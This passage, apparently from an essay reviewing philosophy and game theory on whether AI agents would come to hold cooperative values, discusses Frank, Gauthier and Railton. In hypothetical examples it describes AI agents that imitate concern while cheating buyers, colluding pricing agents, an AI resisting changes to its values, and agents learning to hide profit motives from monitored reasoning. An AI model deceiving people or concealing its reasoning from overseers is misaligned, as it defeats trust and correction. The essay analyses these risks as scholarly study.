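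The design also put selfish agents at a disadvantage. Newborns started with so little health that they usually needed food from a parent, and selfish parents gave them none. The simulation had no separate type for a more calculating egoist, who would have fed its children if it wanted descendants and joined hunts for as long as it benefited. Each agent also had to check before acting that its plan was faithful to its assigned type, which may have discouraged selfish agents from cooperating out of self-interest. Another model, GPT-5, could identify the four types from their behavior about 89% of the time, so the selfish agents were evidently not imitating the others very well. The results suggest that open selfishness does badly in a small group. They provide little evidence about hidden selfishness, and none about how an agent comes to have a moral type, because the researchers assigned the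 types.

### Who benefits from the cooperation?

A norm can help people cooperate and still be bad for outsiders or for those at the bottom of the group. Curry and colleagues' instructions to coders list going to war for one's group and favoring its members as examples of helping the group. Their examples for property include not stealing "from your group at least". The kin-focused agents in the simulation succeeded similarly, by accepting help from everyone and passing it on only to relatives.

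The theory also includes hierarchy, since deference to superiors is one of the seven behaviors. The researchers describe a bargaining solution that divides a resource according to the parties' relative power, so the shares are equal only when the parties are equally powerful. Respect for property can be worse. The researchers found nearly universal support for it, but societies differed in who could own what, and in some cases people owned other people. A norm that protects such ownership may well prevent fights among the owners.

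Similar problems could arise among AI agents. If several bicycle dealers' agents learned to keep prices high together, they would be cooperating effectively, but their customers would pay more. Curry and colleagues could answer that this arrangement, like the bank robbery, sacrifices a larger form of cooperation to a smaller one. That would explain why the rest of us might condemn it, but it does not give the agents a reason to stop if the customers never find out or have nowhere else to go.

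Evolved moral norms can come to cover those outside the group. Sekatskaya notes that people have extended moral concern from the tribe to all humanity and to animals, and thinks it could extend to digital minds. But the usefulness of cooperation is not enough to explain why an AI would be considerate toward people it has no need to cooperate with.

### From a useful norm to a final goal

People can follow a norm that benefits everyone for different motives. Bloom objects that morality-as-cooperation does not explain why people see cooperation as a duty, rather than just liking it as most of them like ice cream. Rats and dogs also cooperate, presumably without any idea of right and wrong. So an animal can solve a cooperation problem without having morality, and the same may be true of a machine.

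People often use moral norms to their own advantage. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other and then divided their joint earnings. The player who had done more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other favored an equal split. Both appealed to fairness, a norm that makes cooperation easier, but each preferred the version of it that would give them more money.

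Curry and colleagues accept that morals are self-serving in the genetic sense, but deny that people therefore calculate how to spread their genes. Evolution gave us rules and feelings that tended to work in the past, and we act on those. A mother usually gets up at night for her crying baby because she loves it, although natural selection favored such love because it helped genes to spread. The philosopher David Wong suggests, in his comment on the study, that evolution may also have made people enjoy relationships for their own sake because this helped them cooperate.

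Selection for cooperation can therefore produce final goals, and in people it sometimes has. This is the best point in favor of the evolutionary case, because it shows that a selfish or impersonal process can create an agent that genuinely cares, though not that it must. The outcome depends partly on whether holding a cooperative value works better than imitating one.

An AI might also be able to remove a value after acquiring it. Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop us caring about babies. Most people would refuse it even for a reward, because they care about babies now and can see what they would do after taking it. An AI that could rewrite itself could remove any of its values in a similar way. She argues that it might refuse to, if it identified with its values and people respected its autonomy. This is plausible, but it assumes that the AI already has the right values.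 An agent that cared only about paperclips would have the same reason to refuse a pill that would make it kind.

Her proposed "Synthetic Social Contract" does not rely entirely on such values. It would give advanced AIs legal rights, including protection from deletion and ownership of the computing resources they need. In return, they would obey the law, pay taxes and contribute to the economy. Sekatskaya expects the contract to hold even if an AI only pretended to care, because a war would be risky, other AIs would help suppress a rebel, and AIs would depend on people for electricity and computer chips. These are sensible reasons for a calculating agent to keep the peace, which makes the contract a way of living with strategic cooperators.

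### Should AI inherit evolved values?

If AI came to hold human norms as final goals, we would still have to ask whether those norms were good. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) consider arguments that use the evolutionary origin of our values to cast doubt on them. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to the debunking arguments, natural selection affected our values in much the same way, because it favored whichever values helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were morally correct.

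Curry and colleagues have a partial answer. They think moral judgments feel objective because whether something promotes cooperation is an objective matter, whatever we would like. Our norms would then reflect something real, namely whether a practice helps people work together. But slavery shows that a practice can do that and still be wrong.

A debunking argument that applied to all our values would leave us with no basis for choosing any for AI. Dale and Saad consider such arguments less plausible than those aimed at particular values, such as favoritism toward our own group or species. If people turned out to be biased against digital minds because our ancestors could cooperate only with living creatures, we would have reason to doubt any decision to ignore what digital minds want. Dale and Saad do not claim that these arguments succeed, but they point out that even a moderately convincing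 one should make us less certain about which values to give an AI.

The AI may also encounter such arguments and change its values in response. If developers taught it to reject favoritism toward one's own species, it might also reject any special concern for friends and family. It would know that people had shaped its values, often for reasons unrelated to moral truth, and might question all of them. Hiding the arguments from it would probably fail, because a capable system could find them online or work them out. Dale and Saad therefore think it safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much, provided that people can correct it later. People could still make an improvement the AI had missed, but a powerful AI that wrongly abandoned its concern for people could do permanent damage.

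Dale and Saad suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. To test it, researchers could present a made-up argument that premature death is not really bad, then have the members vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget. The person would be fictional, but the members would not know that. Under a unanimity rule, one vote against would prevent the killing. The proposal assumes that wrongly doing nothing is safer than wrongly acting, and Dale and Saad acknowledge that this is not always true, for example when an AI is driving on a highway.

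## The case that moral learning is part of general intelligence

Children acquire a moral sense within a few years, without generations of selection for kindness. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Railton (2020) argues that they do it with the same abilities they use to learn about everything else, and that machines might do likewise. If moral sensitivity grows out of the learning that makes a system intelligent, removing it could seriously impair the system's ability to solve problems. This differs from how people often imagine morality, as a separate part that engineers would add to a finished intelligence and could remove without damaging it.

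Railton uses "moral sensitivity" to mean a reliable capacity to detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. The main objection to his argument starts from the possibility that an agent might detect these features without responding to them appropriately.

### From predicting people to judging them

An infant depends on other people for nearly everything, so she needs to predict what they will do. Railton appeals to the Good Regulator Theorem from control theory, which holds that an ideal controller of any system needs a model of that system. For an infant, the most important part of the system is people. By nine months, infants can tell from someone's behavior what that person is trying to do, and by 12 to 16 months they can connect means to goals.

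An infant who modeled other people on her own wishes would predict them badly, because they may want things she doesn't want or believe things she knows to be false. Children gradually learn to represent such differences. Railton compares this to how foraging animals build maps centered on themselves, but also maps that stay the same wherever the animal is. Infants similarly watch how adults treat third parties and use this to decide whom to learn from. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), he calls such representations "quasi-moral" because they record who is helpful or reliable in a way that doesn't depend on any one person's point of view.

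Learning also requires trust. An infant can't check whether her eyes are reliable without using them, so she has to rely on them first and correct her mistakes later. She has to trust other people in the same way, because if she relied on nobody until they had proved reliable, she would never have the experiences that could prove it. Railton calls this default trust, and bad experiences can override it. It extends to cooperation. In their second year, toddlers will try to help a stranger who is failing at a task, without encouragement or reward. A two-year-old working alone solves problems about as well as a chimpanzee of the same age. Humans go on to do better because they work together and learn from what others already know, much of it through language, which is useful only if enough speakers are sincere.

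According to Railton, moral judgment relies on these same abilities. Knowing whether someone acted on purpose helps a child predict that person, decide whether to learn from them and judge whether they did wrong. In the interview, he says that children of three or four will raise their hands before speaking if a substitute teacher tells them to, but if she tells them to jab the next child with a pencil, they refuse and explain that it would hurt. Brain imaging fits this account, since moral judgment seems to draw on a network that also handles memory, imagining the future and working out what others think, though Railton warns that it is too early for firm conclusions.

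He thinks a machine could learn in a similar way, without human feelings, if it modeled other people's goals and gave those goals weight in its decisions. A customer service system, for example, has to work out what people need and how to solve problems with them. The bicycle dealer's agent would become sensitive to moral considerations while learning to sell bicycles.

This account convincingly explains how the agent might come to understand its buyers. To predict a buyer, the agent has to represent what the buyer wants, but it doesn't have to want the buyer to get it. The agent could use the same model of its buyers to predict which ones are unlikely to inspect the frame.

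### Trolleys and trust

Railton also draws on polls of his students at the University of Michigan, who answered confidentially on keypads during lectures. He gave them versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone intervenes in a way that kills one other person. He then asked how their trust in a roommate would change if they learned the roommate had intervened.

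| Case | Intervention | Students in favor | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the trolley to a sidetrack, where it kills one worker | About 80% | Mostly none |
| Loop | Divert it to a track that loops back, where one worker's body stops it | About 80% | Mostly none |
| Wave | Wave the five workers to safety, which leads another worker to step onto the track | 70–90% | Mostly none |
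| Footbridge | Push a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley | About 25% | Mostly lower |
| Beckon | Beckon a large man onto the track, where his body stops the trolley | 30–40% | Mostly lower |

The students' verdicts on these cases match whether they would trust someone who acted that way. Railton infers that they imagine what kind of person would do so and whether they could rely on such a person. Two other explanations each fail to fit one of the cases. Some philosophers have suggested that we object to using a person as a means of saving others, but most students approve in Loop, where the worker is used as a means. Some psychologists blame a gut reaction against physical force, which would not explain why students disapprove in Beckon, where nobody touches the man.

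Railton calls the polls only suggestive because they were not controlled experiments. The students may also have lost trust in the roommate because they had already judged the act wrong. Even if Railton is right about how people make moral judgments, the polls don't show that everyone who can make them cares about the people involved.

### Does indifference to others impair thinking?

If moral sensitivity and intelligence develop together, people who lack one should tend to have less of the other. Railton cites research that found psychopaths have serious trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves.

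However, psychopathy is a cluster of traits. Some, such as callousness, involve a lack of concern for other people, but traits such as impulsiveness do not. Railton's argument works only if the trouble with thinking comes from the lack of concern.

In *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019) combined the results of many studies and found an overall correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy, which means that differences in one account for about 0.5% of the variation in the other. Affective traits such as callousness were associated with lower intelligence, as Railton would expect, but interpersonal traits such as charm and manipulation were associated with higher intelligence.

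The problems Railton describes are closer to deficits in executive functions, such as planning, switching between tasks and suppressing impulses. *Executive functions in psychopathy*, another meta-analysis, links these deficits only to antisocial and lifestyle traits, such as disinhibition. Interpersonal and affective traits were sometimes linked to better performance.

*The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men* (Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 811 men. Those with more interpersonal traits, such as glibness and lying, did better on verbal tests, including one that required them to suppress an automatic response. Those with more antisocial traits did worse on that test. Affective traits had no reliable association with any test after correction for the number of comparisons, and no trait predicted scores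 on a planning puzzle. All the associations were small.

Poor self-control therefore seems to go with impulsive and antisocial traits more than with indifference to others. Affective traits are associated with lower intelligence, which still gives Railton some support, but this correlation in people could come from something in human brain development that machines don't share.

Railton has a stronger argument about communities. He accepts that manipulative people can be intelligent and can succeed for a long time by taking advantage of others. But exploiting a community of knowledge is different from building and sustaining one, and no known human society consists mainly of people who exploit it. In his example, self-driving cars that share their data would learn to drive safely in far more situations than cars that each keep their data for their own advantage.

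This gives developers a good reason to want cooperative agents, but it does not show that a single uncooperative agent would be less intelligent. The dealer's agent enters a market where most sellers are already honest, so it can learn from their listings and benefit from buyers' trust without contributing to either. Cars might also share data simply because one company owns them all.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

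In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that moral understanding does not give an agent a motive to act morally. He accepts that a superintelligence might answer moral questions better than any person and write excellent ethics papers. But the orthogonality thesis is about an agent's final goals, and an agent that ultimately wants only paperclips has no motive to act on its moral answers.

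The agent would also normally have no reason to change its goal, just as it would refuse a pill that made it kind. In a short summary of his paper, Dung compares it to a football player who wants his team to win and so has a reason not to start supporting the other side.

People do change their final goals, though. Dung suggests that our only final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is hard to accept, because it would mean that nobody's love for their children is a final goal. Dung's better answer is that, whatever happens in people, the process that gives an AI its goals may be separate from its reasoning.

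Dung argues that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, a critic must show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn particular abilities. He doubts this because reinforcement learning can make a system very good at maximizing almost any score. For example, some video game agents have learned to go around in circles forever because this earned points. Dung leaves open whether the same variety of rewards could produce the broad abilities needed in the real world, and whether his reasoning applies to systems trained in other ways. These gaps are important because language models learn a great deal in pretraining. He also assumes that the reward determines the agent's final goal, although the same reward can strengthen different motives.

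Default trust is the nearest thing in Railton's account to the evidence Dung asks for. It is a disposition to act, and an infant could not learn without it. But relying on people for information is not the same as caring about them. A purely selfish player in a repeated game may also begin by cooperating, if it values future rewards enough. And a language model can learn from text that people have already written, so it doesn't need their continued goodwill. Agents that learn by working with live partners are more like infants, because their partners can stop helping. But strategic cooperation could be enough to keep them helping.

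### Could an AI reconsider its own goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think a highly intelligent AI might reconsider its goals. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal, from general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child may decide that winning isn't the point and let the child win. Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, which is the kind Bostrom has in mind. But they argue that an AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that the thesis isn't credible for a generally intelligent agent without substantial new arguments.

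Müller and Cannon imagine a superhuman program that plays the board game Go. People who warn about AI suppose that the program could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but could not think that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. By the same reasoning, if the dealer's agent can work out that its reputation affects revenue, it might also be able to ask whether revenue is worth pursuing.

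Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an AI could ask whether to change its goal, but would have only its present goal as a standard for comparing alternatives. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and would usually keep the goal it had. The Go program could likewise understand the claim about promises but reject it as false, because it takes "better" to mean winning more games. Intelligence also involves rejecting false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

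Häggström describes one situation in which an agent would change its goal. A more powerful AI that can read the paperclip maximizer's code orders it to start caring about ecosystems. The more powerful AI will destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximizer refuses, and will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer agrees. The maximizer agrees because this leads to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) therefore separates two versions of the thesis. The strong version holds that almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, while the weak version holds only that each such pair is compatible in some environment. Life among people might then rule out certain goals, but the dealer's customers, unlike the more powerful AI, can't read an agent's goals or enforce their terms.

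Häggström's reply works best for an agent with one clear final goal. He suggests that people reconsider their goals partly because they don't know clearly what they want. Language models may resemble us in this. If the dealer's agent cared about both revenue and buyers, it could notice that the two conflict and let its concern for buyers limit its pursuit of revenue. It could also put revenue first. Reflection may help an agent with some concern for people act on it more consistently, but it is less clear how reflection could create that concern in an agent that had none.

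### If moral judgment motivates by itself

Häggström's reply also assumes that "better" has no meaning independent of the agent's goals. Moral realists disagree, because they believe that some moral claims are objectively true. Häggström admits that most of his reasoning would fail if such truths existed, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and if learning them would compel it to act accordingly. The last condition is a form of moral internalism, the view that moral judgment motivates. He doubts that all three conditions hold. Even if they did, people might not be safe. If the moral truth were that we should create as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace us with something that felt more of it.

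Still, many philosophers accept parts of this picture. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

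Many internalists claim only that moral judgment motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might not meet that condition. Dung therefore considers a stronger version, on which anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. The standard objection is the amoralist, who understands morality very well and may give excellent moral advice, but feels no motivation to follow it. Strong internalists usually reply that the amoralist's statements don't express sincere moral judgments, rather than denying that such people exist.

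Suppose the dealer's agent says it would be wrong to hide the cracked frame, then hides it. Strong internalism allows this. It implies only that the agent did not sincerely judge that hiding the crack was wrong, which doesn't help the buyer.

How we define intelligence doesn't affect what an agent can do. This is true of Bostrom's narrow definition, and it would also be true if a defender insisted that an agent unable to make sincere moral judgments lacks a kind of knowledge and so isn't really superintelligent.

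### What would count as evidence

None of these replies shows how often training would produce an agent that understands morality but doesn't care about it. As Dung notes, Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. His argument is better read as a claim about what systems tend to become when they learn among people, so an imagined paperclip maximizer can't refute it.

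The claim needs evidence from training because the outcome may depend on how a system learns and from whom. Railton says he has no expertise in how artificial systems should learn ethics. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he adds that children with the wrong incentives will learn that they can't trust other people. Even ordinary social learning has what he calls a dark side, since young children come to favor members of their own group.

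Researchers could test Railton's idea that moral sensitivity is hard to remove by training an agent to sell honestly, then rewarding it for hiding faults. They would measure whether it becomes worse at understanding buyers or solving unrelated problems. Retraining can damage a model for other reasons, so they would need to compare it with a copy retrained just as much for a harmless purpose, such as writing shorter listings. If only the dishonest agent lost much ability, that would support Railton. If it understood buyers as well as before and used that understanding to cheat them, its social intelligence would not have depended on treating them well.

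## When it pays to hold a cooperative value instead of imitating one

An agent that understands buyers without caring about them can imitate one that does care. The imitation works as long as buyers judge sellers only by what they do. But if buyers can also partly detect a seller's motives, and can take their business elsewhere, the imitator may lose sales that a sincere seller would win. Rewards for good behavior would then favor agents that care about buyers. This is the strongest argument that success among people could give an agent prosocial values, and it depends on how well people can tell sincere cooperators from pretenders.

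### Why a conscience can be profitable

The economist Robert Frank made this argument about people in *Passions within Reason* (1988). Suppose the bicycle dealer wants to open a second shop in a distant town, where the manager could steal with no risk of being caught. Someone who cares only about money would steal, so the dealer won't open the shop with that person in charge, whatever they promise. The dealer can hire someone who would feel too guilty to steal, so the guilt that keeps this person from taking easy money also gets them the job.

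The guilt is profitable only if the dealer can recognize it in advance. Frank thought emotions have outward signs that are hard to fake, such as blushing, changes in the voice and movements of facial muscles that few people can control. Cheats can survive because these signs are imperfect and looking for them takes effort.

A small example similar to Frank's model shows how. Two business partners earn 4 each if both are honest and 2 each if both cheat. A cheat with an honest partner earns 6 and leaves the partner with nothing. An honest person can spend 1 on checking candidates and be sure of finding an honest partner, which leaves 3. An honest person who doesn't check earns, on average, 4 times the share of honest people in the population. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if fewer than three-quarters of people are honest. Below that level, honest people check and earn 3, while cheats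 can only partner with each other and earn 2, so honesty spreads. Above it, nobody checks, and cheats earn more than honest people. The population settles at about three-quarters honest.

Frank's dealer can also refuse to hire. In *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013), Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argue that this freedom was central to the evolution of fairness. Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can't change partners, so they can respond to cheating only by defecting in return. When people can choose their partners, they can leave those who cheat, and they compete to be chosen. Someone who keeps too much of the joint proceeds loses partners to more generous rivals, and someone who gives away too much could have found a better deal elsewhere, so both pressures favor fair shares.

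Baumard and colleagues argue that a real preference for fairness may be the most efficient way to get a reputation for it. People who are fair only when it benefits them have to work out each time whether anyone will find out, and a mistake can ruin their reputation. Suppose cheating gains 2 but has a 5% chance of destroying a reputation worth 100. The expected loss is 5, which is more than the gain. A pretender who estimates the chance at 1% expects to lose only 1, so he cheats and on average ends up worse off than someone who never considers cheating. The sincere person does better in this example only because the pretender underestimates the risk, and a pretender who estimated it correctly would not cheat either.

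### Gauthier's condition

The philosopher David Gauthier worked out how well people must be able to judge each other for holding a cooperative value to benefit them. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argues against the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he would gain by it. Gauthier calls such a person a straightforward maximizer. A constrained maximizer keeps to a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement with anyone she expects to do the same, even if she could gain more by cheating. If she expects the other person to cheat, she protects herself by acting as a straightforward maximizer would.

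Constrained and straightforward maximizers behave alike in much of ordinary life, because even a straightforward maximizer cooperates when he expects to meet a partner again. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, points out that they differ in the last round, when a constrained maximizer will still cooperate if she expects the other player to be one too, while a straightforward maximizer will not. She could do better in any given choice by cheating, so her disposition benefits her through the opportunities it brings.

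If nobody could tell the two types apart, the Foole would win, because he could do everything a constrained maximizer does and also cheat her. If dispositions were perfectly visible, constrained maximizers would cooperate only with each other, and he would lose. Gauthier thought real people are "translucent", meaning others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

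Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out Gauthier's calculation for this middle case. Scale the payoffs so that successfully exploiting someone is worth 1 and being the victim is worth 0. Let *u*′ be the payoff when nobody cooperates and *u*″ the higher payoff when both do. The letters *r*, *p* and *q* now take on new meanings:

- *r* is the share of sincere cooperators in the population.
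- *p* is the chance that two sincere cooperators who meet will recognize each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a pretender who meets a sincere cooperator will recognize her and fool her.

A sincere cooperator can always expect at least *u*′, unless a pretender fools her. She meets another sincere cooperator and recognizes them with probability *rp*, which adds *u*″ − *u*′. She meets a pretender who fools her with probability (1 − *r*)*q*, which costs her the *u*′ she would otherwise have had. Her expected payoff is

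*u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′.

A pretender also starts from *u*′. With probability *rq* he meets a sincere cooperator and exploits her, which adds 1 − *u*′. His expected payoff is

*u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′).

Sincerity pays better when the first expression is larger than the second. Subtracting *u*′ from both and moving her losses to the other side gives

*rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) > *rq*(1 − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*qu*′.

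Dividing both sides by *rq*(*u*″ − *u*′) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/(*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)).

The first term on the right compares the gain from cheating with the gain from cooperating. The second term is the extra danger from pretenders, which grows as sincere cooperators become rarer. If *u*′ is 1/3 and *u*″ is 2/3, the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/*r*.

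| Share of sincere cooperators (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 11 |

In a market where half the traders are sincere, two sincere traders might recognize each other 60% of the time, and pretenders might fool them 10% of the time. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 6, above the required 3, and sincere traders earn about 0.42 on average against 0.37 for pretenders. If pretenders learn to fool sincere traders 30% of the time, the ratio falls to 2 and pretenders earn more, at 0.43 against 0.38.

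With a ratio of 6, sincere traders do better than cheats only if more than a fifth of traders are already sincere. A few sincere newcomers in a market full of cheats would do worse than the cheats, even though traders are fairly good at telling who is sincere. Gauthier's argument can therefore more easily explain how sincerity survives than how it begins.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds the possibility of accidental exploitation, which Gauthier had ignored, and raises a deeper problem. Gauthier presents the calculation as a reason for rational people in general to become constrained maximizers. But if everyone is choosing a disposition at once, nobody can treat the share of sincere people as fixed. Franssen argues that the reasoning works only for a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. This objection is serious for a theory of morality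 but less serious for the dealer's agent, because it joins a market of people whose characters are mostly settled and won't change in response to one new seller.

### Can people spot a defector?

Frank tested his idea with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Groups of three students who didn't know each other talked for up to half an hour. Each student then went to a separate room, played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, and predicted what each of them would choose. About a quarter of the choices were defections. When students predicted that someone would defect, they were often wrong, but they were right more than half the time, compared with about a quarter if they had guessed at random.

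This supports Gauthier's claim that people are translucent. However, the stakes were small, and the defectors were students with no particular practice at deception. In some sessions students could also make promises, so one might have predicted that another would defect because they avoided making a promise, without reading anything in their face. The result gives little reason to expect similar accuracy against a professional swindler, whose income depends on keeping *q* high.

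People also judge each other by how they decide. In *Cooperate without Looking* (2015), Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak explain why we might prefer a friend who helps without asking how much trouble it will be. In their model, one player can look at how tempting it would be to cheat before deciding whether to cooperate. The other player sees whether the first one looked and can end the relationship.

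Suppose a customer's future business is worth 30 to a seller. Cheating would gain the seller 5 on nine occasions out of ten and 100 on the tenth. The average gain is 14.5, so a seller who never looks at the gain before deciding does better by staying honest and keeping the customer. A seller who looks will cheat when the gain is 100. If that one betrayal would cost the customer more than nine honest deals are worth, the customer should leave any seller who looks, so even a selfish seller does better by not looking.

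Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested this with people in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (2016). Participants could check how much helping someone would cost them before deciding whether to help. Others then chose how much money to entrust to them. Participants checked less often when the others would find out. Those who helped without checking were trusted more, and they did return more of the money.

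So the signal was informative even though some people were evidently managing their image. Not looking doesn't have to come from concern for others, since it can also benefit the person who does it. But like a value, it keeps a seller honest even in the rare case where cheating would be most profitable, because a seller who really doesn't look never finds out that the case has arisen.

### A pretender with a perfect record

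In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd who uses a ring of invisibility to kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that anyone with such a ring would act unjustly. Davis (2017), in *Cooperative Capital Contractarianism*, uses the story to challenge Gauthier, and imagines a "momentary" straightforward maximizer who behaves exactly like a constrained maximizer until he is certain that cheating will have no further consequences.

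Davis compares the types in a prisoner's dilemma. Each prisoner serves 4 years if both keep quiet and 16 if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves 20. In a population with equal numbers of each type, constrained maximizers serve 13.3 years on average and ordinary straightforward maximizers serve 16. Momentary ones serve only 10.7, because constrained maximizers mistake them for fellow constrained maximizers and keep quiet.

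Davis says that this works even if everyone's type is fully transparent, because the momentary maximizer has lived his whole life as a constrained one. But that is his record, not his disposition. If others could see his disposition, they would see that he was waiting for a safe opportunity. The example does show that sincere people fare badly when their partners rely on records alone. A pretender with a spotless record is then as convincing as a sincere cooperator, so *q* equals *p* and *p*/*q* is 1. Gauthier's condition can never hold at that ratio, because the gain from exploiting a cooperator is always greater than the gain from cooperating with one.

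The bicycle dealer is in this position after a year of good reviews. The agent's motives can affect its success only if the dealer or the buyers have some evidence about how it would behave in situations that have not come up.

Visibility can also produce cooperation without changing anyone's values. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) consider people who believe that a decision to defect might show, for instance because their partner might sense their guilt. Take the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let *a* be the probability that the partner notices the decision in time and defects as well. Against an otherwise cooperative partner, defecting earns 5 − 4*a* on average and cooperating earns 3, so cooperating earns more when *a* is above 0.5. A purely selfish player who believes *a* is that high will cooperate even in a single round. Capraro and Halpern show that the assumption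 reproduces many patterns in how people play such games.

Partners who can see an agent's intentions when it chooses therefore give it a reason to intend to cooperate this time. They favor a lasting cooperative value only if they can also see what the agent would do if it were sure that nobody could tell.

### What kind of disposition wins trust

Even perfect visibility does not necessarily favor kindness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Peter Danielson's work on computer programs that can read and run each other's code before they play a prisoner's dilemma. Such programs can easily get stuck. If each is designed to do the opposite of the other, they may keep checking each other forever without making a move. Danielson still built an approximation of a constrained maximizer, which cooperates with copies of itself and with programs that always cooperate, and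 defects against programs that always defect.

Another of his programs, a reciprocal cooperator, does as well as the constrained maximizer against constrained maximizers, other reciprocal cooperators and constant defectors. It does better against programs that always cooperate, because it defects when their code shows that they will not retaliate. With the usual payoffs it gets 5 from each such meeting, while the constrained maximizer gets 3. An agent with a prosocial value would give some weight to the interests of these defenseless partners, but visibility alone does not reward it for doing so.

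Gauthier's cooperators are also less generous than they may sound. He thinks someone willing to accept any deal that beats no cooperation will keep getting the worst deals, because others will offer her as little as they can. A constrained maximizer should therefore insist on terms that are close to fair. This makes her a reliable partner, but she may still care only about her own welfare.

McClennen suggests that she may prefer to act on the cooperative plan, rather than holding back from what she most wants to do, even though she would have liked the result of cheating better if she had considered it on its own. This preference comes close to having promise-keeping as a final goal, and it would guide her in the last round as well as the first. But it would cover only the people she has agreements with.

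In people like Frank's guilty manager, a disposition that wins trust may bring wider concern for others, because both rely on the same emotions. Frank observed that travelers tip in distant restaurants they will never visit again, which suggests that feelings useful in some relationships also affect how people treat strangers. An artificial agent could perhaps meet its partners' demands with a narrower disposition.

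### What changes for software

Frank's signs, such as blushing, work because a pretender cannot easily produce them at will. A language model cannot blush. It can write that it would feel terrible about cheating a buyer, but a model that doesn't care can produce the same sentence, because both have learned from text how conscientious people talk. Words were always easier to fake than a blush, and training a model to sound trustworthy makes them easier still.

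Railton thinks emotions may not be necessary for commitment. Corporations and governments have no unified consciousness or feelings, yet they make contracts, keep them and police each other's compliance. He expects that artificial agents with enough ability to regulate themselves and represent others' goals could negotiate terms that all sides would keep. But he also notes that corporations' inner workings are not fully transparent, and that we are still working out how to deal with them. We trust corporations partly because of outside institutions such as audits and courts, which also constrain strategic cooperators, so the comparison would equally fit an agent that kept its contracts for fear of a lawsuit.

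Bostrom points out that software agents can easily copy themselves exactly, so people can learn about all the copies by studying one. A tester could put the same agent through the sale of the cracked bicycle a thousand times, with a different buyer each time, which nobody can do with a human manager. Copies also share a reputation. If each buyer has a 1% chance of discovering a hidden fault, and copies of the agent hide faults in 300 sales, the chance that at least one buyer finds out is about 95%. Routine cheating would soon become known, although a strategic agent could cheat only when the gain was unusually large.

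A swindler who can buy access to the same model can also rehearse a trick against it until the trick works, then use it on every shop that employs the agent. In Gauthier's terms, this raises *q*, because the sincere agent becomes easier to exploit. But one company could increase *r* by putting a sincere agent into thousands of shops at once. Sincere agents would then not have to survive as a tiny minority until others joined them.

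Software can also keep much longer and more accurate records than people can. Every message and price could go into a log that future customers can search, which would make ordinary cheating riskier and help buyers compare agents. But if the developer retrains the model, the old reviews may describe a system that no longer exists, and a dealer with a dishonest agent might rename it.

An agent's written reasoning is not a reliable way for buyers to tell whether it "looked" at the profit from cheating before it chose. Buyers rarely see this reasoning, and it may not include everything that affected the decision. If customers or developers rewarded agents for reasoning that never mentioned the profit, agents might learn to leave the profit out while still taking it into account. The people in Jordan's experiments likewise looked less when others were watching.

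Finally, developers can inspect a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, but so far researchers understand only parts of what they find. Danielson's programs could read each other because their strategies were short, explicit rules, whereas a language model has no line of code that specifies whether it would cheat an emigrating buyer. The buyer usually can't inspect the weights anyway and has to rely on what the developer reports.

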